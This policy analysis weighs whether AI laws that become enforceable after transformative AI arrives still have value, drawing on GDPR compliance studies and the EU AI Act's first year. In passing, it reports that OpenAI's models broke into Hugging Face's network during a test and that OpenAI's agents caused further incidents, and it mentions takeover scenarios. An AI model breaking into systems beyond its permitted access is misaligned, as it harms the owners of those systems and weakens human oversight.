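Marsh would have a government begin with the useful measures that take years to prepare, since others can wait. These include a register of AI chips and a way to restrict data centres to running existing models, which would need a few thousand trained installers and auditors. Delay makes this work harder, because there are more chips to find each year and China makes more of its own. Marsh also wants a joint congressional committee on artificial general intelligence with a two-year term and the power to demand documents from AI companies.

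How to divide effort between quick and slow laws depends on how much good each would do. On Halstead's August forecast, a one-year law is 2.7 times as likely to bind in time as one that takes 79 months. If both are equally likely to pass, the slow law deserves priority only if it would do more than 2.7 times as much good. On Kokotajlo's forecast the multiple is at least 4.7, and on Lifland's it is about two. Under timelines of ten years or more it is close to one, so the law that would do more good deserves priority regardless of speed. Someone who thinks reporting duties would achieve almost nothing might still prefer the slow law even at a multiple of 2.7, or look for a measure that is both quick and strong, which is how Lifland arrives at a pause.

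The August figures do not support the argument that people should plan only for later transformative AI because no law can be ready for an early arrival. Even on Kokotajlo's figures, a one-year law has a 47% chance of being ready in time. A more persuasive argument is that what people do now matters most if transformative AI is close, because if it is 15 years away, better-informed legislators will have time to do the work later. This does not apply to slow tasks that get harder with delay, such as tracking chips.

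Mowshowitz proposes that a good plan must not depend on having time beyond 2027 and must not fail if the crucial events come later. Audited disclosure of computing power would probably meet both conditions, since companies could begin within months and a regulator could keep using the results for years. A copy of the AI Act introduced in 2027 would fail the first condition. A one-year pause with no follow-up prepared would fail the second, and it might use up the political support needed for a later measure.

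## What is a law worth if transformative AI arrives before it is enforced?

An unenforced law has some effect, but how much depends heavily on the kind of law. From August 2025 to August 2026, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties under the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission could not fine them. Most of the leading developers signed the voluntary Code of Practice. The Act required developers to publish summaries of their training data, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026.

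The sceptical argument about AI legislation assumes that a law is worth little if it becomes enforceable after transformative AI has arrived. Let *p* be the chance that a law binds in time, *V* its value if it does, and *r* the share of that value it keeps if it comes too late. Its expected worth is

*V* × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*]

The sceptic sets *r* at about zero. On Halstead's August forecast, a law with a three-year lead time has a 40% chance of binding before the automated coder arrives, so the sceptic would value it at about 0.4*V*. If it kept half its value when late (*r* = 0.5), it would be worth 0.7*V*. But *r* can also be negative, because an unenforced law can do harm. A law as slow as the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems has a 26% chance of being in time, and its expected value would be negative if *r* were below about −0.35.

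Nobody has measured *r* for any law, but there is evidence on some of the things that go into it.

### What companies did before the GDPR applied

Anticipatory compliance means companies change their conduct before a duty binds them or anyone can enforce it. The GDPR is the best place to look for it, because companies had two years to prepare and researchers monitored websites during the last few months of that period.

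*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) tracked 6,579 popular websites across the EU. By the day the GDPR began to apply, 84.5% of them had a privacy policy, and in some countries up to 15.7% had just added one. Of the sites with an existing policy, 72.6% updated it close to that day. The share with cookie notices rose from about 46% in January 2018 to 62%.

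These changes were cheap and easy to see, and a company can rewrite its privacy policy without collecting any less data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors, many of which handle visitors' data, used by more than 27,000 websites. Vendor use fell by 15% for EU visitors in the week after the GDPR applied, but returned to its old level by the end of 2018. In a survey that TrustArc, which sells privacy software, ran in summer 2018, only 20% of companies thought they complied.

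Some companies used the time before the GDPR was enforced to limit its reach. In April 2018 Reuters reported that Facebook would move 1.5 billion users outside Europe from a contract with its Irish company to one with its American company, so that the law would not cover them.

Most of the change that researchers measured came in the last months before the deadline. If transformative AI arrived halfway through a two-year grace period, companies might have done very little by then. The studies started too late to record earlier internal work, such as appointing data protection officers, so they probably understate how much companies did before the deadline. But those companies were preparing for a fixed date and for fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A law with an uncertain date or small penalties would give them less reason to hurry.

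### The AI Act's year without fines

Signing the Code of Practice was the easiest way for a developer to show that it took the AI Act seriously. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Kroet. The European Commission's current list has 21, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as "overreach", and no Chinese developer was on the first list, as TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricted innovation.

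It is harder to tell what the signatures changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies have published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than half of them in 2025. The AI Act may have encouraged some of these, but companies had already promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

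The training-data summary is a better test because the duty applied to new models from August 2025, the AI Office had supplied a template, and anyone can check whether a summary exists. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that three signatories had released new models without one. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found that none of the leading developers had published a summary by March, seven months after the duty began. Of the five summaries they could grade, Microsoft's failed and the other four, mostly from small open-source teams, passed.

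Counts by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, rose quickly once the Commission could impose fines:

| Date | Summaries found | Models missing a summary |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A handful, none from the leading developers | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the latest from its *GPAI Training Transparency*. Part of the increase must be due to new models and a more thorough search. But the leading developers went from none to several within five months, and the simplest explanation is that they were waiting until ignoring the duty could cost them money. Chinese developers followed the same pattern. In August the lab found a summary only from MiniMax, and by December it had also found summaries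 from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

Most of these summaries gave readers little information. In December the lab gave nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's graded models a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both. In August it had found that no developer named the specific websites it had crawled, though the template calls for them.

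Signing the code seems to have made little difference to companies' summaries. Meta's summaries got the same grades as most of Anthropic's, and all 46 models on the lab's list of missing summaries belong to companies that signed. That list includes nothing from Alibaba or Moonshot, two large Chinese developers, so it isn't evidence that signatories behave worse.

Two broader comparisons also found a small gap. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) scored the documentation of 39 models on a 42-point scale. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3, though signatories scored lower on training data and computing power. Many of these models are older and have until August 2027 to comply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also found signatories slightly ahead. In both studies, the lead came mostly from information about how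 customers may use the models, which companies selling access need to provide anyway.

Wan and colleagues also reported that the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. They had changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which had all signed the code, scored lower than the year before. IBM, which had also signed, scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

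Smaller developers have barely reacted in public. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and found 1,394 that mentioned the act, or 0.033%. This is a weak measure, because a developer can comply without naming the law. The paper did find one clear case of early compliance, in which the owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 retired both models, partly to get ahead of the act's requirements.

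All of this evidence is about duties that outsiders can check. The duties that matter most to people worried about catastrophe, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, produce documents that go to regulators. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent the year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers to improve their risk practices. These talks may have achieved very little, or more than the public record suggests.

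### Staff, information and powers

A law can also matter because it prepares the government. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. It could move this fast partly because its staff had spent a year learning who the developers were and what they had to document.

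The AI Act's panel of 60 independent scientists had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The flow of information was worse. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the act (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Developers of the most capable models had by then been required for almost a year to report serious incidents. It is unclear whether a break-in during a test counts as one, but a reporting duty with no penalty evidently did not prompt OpenAI to notify the EU first.

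The powers themselves were useful sooner. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after further incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Officials in Washington had no comparable statute in June and used export controls instead. But the Commission had only made a threat at a press briefing, and American companies may doubt that Brussels would risk a recall. President Trump had already threatened retaliation over a fine on Google that July.

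### Liability and copying

Companies may also have to answer later for what they do now. The Commission would probably struggle to fine a developer for a breach that ended before August 2026, because EU law does not allow penalties that did not exist when the breach occurred. But failing to publish a required summary is a breach that continues until the summary is published. Documents that the act required in 2025 will also still exist in 2027, when an investigator or a court may want them.

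Legislators sometimes go further and impose liability for past conduct. The American Superfund law of 1980 made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped before it passed, often legally, and courts upheld it. A developer therefore cannot be sure that it will never be liable for conduct that is legal today. Probably few executives act on such a distant risk, and the liability matters only if courts still function and the developer can pay.

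Other governments can copy a law before it takes effect. New York's governor and legislature adopted much of California's SB 53 in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. In early 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill resembling Colorado's AI act, but the governor vetoed it, and Colorado later repealed its own act. Copying gives a law influence beyond its own territory, but before the law takes effect, nobody knows whether its provisions work.

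### How an unenforced law can do harm

Each postponement gives companies a reason to prepare later for the next deadline. A firm that finished its high-risk paperwork for August 2026 spent the money 16 months before it had to, and a firm that prepared for Colorado's 2024 act prepared for duties that never took effect. There is little direct evidence that companies delay on purpose for this reason. They may also delay without a postponement, since the deadline for training-data summaries never moved and the leading developers still waited.

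The public may also think it has protection that it lacks. The Commission's spokesman said in September that the act was "fully enforced", but the rules for high-risk systems are still at least a year away. By March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervising AI products. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to begin monitoring companies. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, had reported the day before that these posts were only proposed and depended on the 2027 budget.

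Companies may add to the false comfort. Of the Hugging Face pages that mentioned the act, 81% made a statement about compliance or who was responsible for it, usually in a sentence or short paragraph that did not explain how the developer complied. This harm is plausible but unproven, because no survey shows that such statements make the public worry less.

A rough legal category can become standard practice before anyone tests it. One developer on Hugging Face declared its model exempt because training had used fewer than 10^23 operations. That figure comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, and the act's rules on how people use a model can still apply below it. Open Future thinks the AI Office's template for data summaries is too lax because it allows broad ranges where it could have required exact figures. Companies that have built their reporting around the template will now have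 a reason to defend it.

Finally, a weak law can block a stronger one. Governor Hochul used SB 53 as leverage to cut down New York's RAISE Act before either law was in force. A federal law that overrode state laws would do this on a larger scale. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would avoid this by leaving states free to go further. But SB 53 did not end the demand for regulation. The three strongest federal bills appeared after it took effect, because a year of alarming incidents mattered more to their sponsors than California already having a reporting law.

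### Which laws keep the most value

How much value a law keeps when it is late depends mainly on whether its benefits need a regulator's check. The ratings here are judgements:

| Type of law | What it provides before any penalty | Value kept if late |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | An order that officials can issue at once | High, if officials know when to use it |
| Whistleblower protection | A right that employees can use themselves | High, if anyone comes forward |
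| Disclosure and incident reports | Information that anyone can use | Medium, because companies can hold back |
| Product conformity rules | Companies' own paperwork | Low |

Conformity rules rank lowest because their benefit comes from someone checking a product against a standard before it goes on sale. Without the standard and the checker, a buyer has to rely on the seller's claims. One developer on Hugging Face labelled its work uncertified because "no competent authority exists to confer EU AI Act conformity". The rules still have some value, since preparing for them may lead a company to keep better logs or test its data.

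Journalists, investors, foreign governments and rival companies can all read a published safety framework, and the FTC can compare it with what the company does. Information that is already public stays useful even if the law behind it changes. But the EU's experience shows that companies delay and dilute disclosures while nobody can fine them, so a disclosure duty should start quickly and carry a penalty from the first day. SB 53's duties and penalties took effect three months after signature.

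ARI also objects that laws like California's require a safety framework without requiring that it be adequate. That is right, and a late disclosure law will not make an unsafe developer safe. But legislators can still learn from the disclosures which developers have weak frameworks, and they need that information to write a stricter law.

Whistleblower protection depends least on a regulator, because an employee punished for speaking up can usually bring the case. Employees are also a good source of information about misconduct. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 7% for the SEC. But it found no rise in the employees' share after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened protection in 2002, so a legal right alone may not persuade people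 to risk their careers.

The EU introduced its AI whistleblower measures in the wrong order. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), but the AI Act's legal protection for people who used it began only in August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*). In the months between, the people best placed to report on developers had the least protection. Starting both on the same day would have cost companies almost nothing.

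Emergency powers are most useful when AI moves faster than the rules, which is the situation the sceptic has in mind. They can also do the most damage in the wrong hands. ARI proposes that an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, which would limit abuse without slowing the first response.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, reach a similar list by looking instead for measures that impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research is not dangerous. They want Congress to require incident reports and published risk management, protect whistleblowers, and give the government's testing centre, CAISI, at least $84 million a year. They would let companies decide what to publish about the science behind their models. None of these measures depends on technical standards that do not exist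 yet.

Suppose, using shares invented for illustration, that a disclosure law keeps half its value if it is enforced after transformative AI arrives, and a conformity law keeps a tenth. With a lead time of 79 months, the disclosure law would be worth 0.63*V* and the conformity law 0.33*V* on Halstead's forecast. To justify equal effort, the conformity law would need to do nearly twice as much good as the disclosure law when enforced in time.

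### If governments can still act afterwards

Enforcing a law after transformative AI arrives is worth nothing if people no longer obey officials. In the takeover that Christiano fears, all laws would fail at once. If governments can still enforce laws, one that comes too late for the first transformative system can still cover the later systems that will probably follow.

Suppose five developers reach the milestone four months apart, and a law becomes enforceable ten months after the first. The law is too late for the first three arrivals but in time for the last two, and it covers every later model from all five developers. The real gaps may be short, since the AI Accountability Lab cites reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is comparable with the larger American models. With shorter gaps, the law would be in time for fewer arrivals, but the government would then face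 several competing companies, none of which could easily dictate terms to it.

If the first developer used its AI to improve the next one so fast that nobody could catch up, regulators would face one company with a large advantage. A statute would then help only if the company still needed something the government controlled, such as electricity, chips or access to courts and customers.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of a law that came late and still mattered. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Five countries had tested them when the treaty entered into force in 1970, and nine have them today. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because alliances and cost also held the number down. It may also have been easier to enforce than AI rules would be, because making bomb material takes large plants that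 inspectors can find.

A year's delay matters less for laws on unemployment or market power, because those problems build up gradually, than for rules against misuse. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, people will have copied them long before a regulator orders the developer to withdraw them, and the copies can't be recalled.
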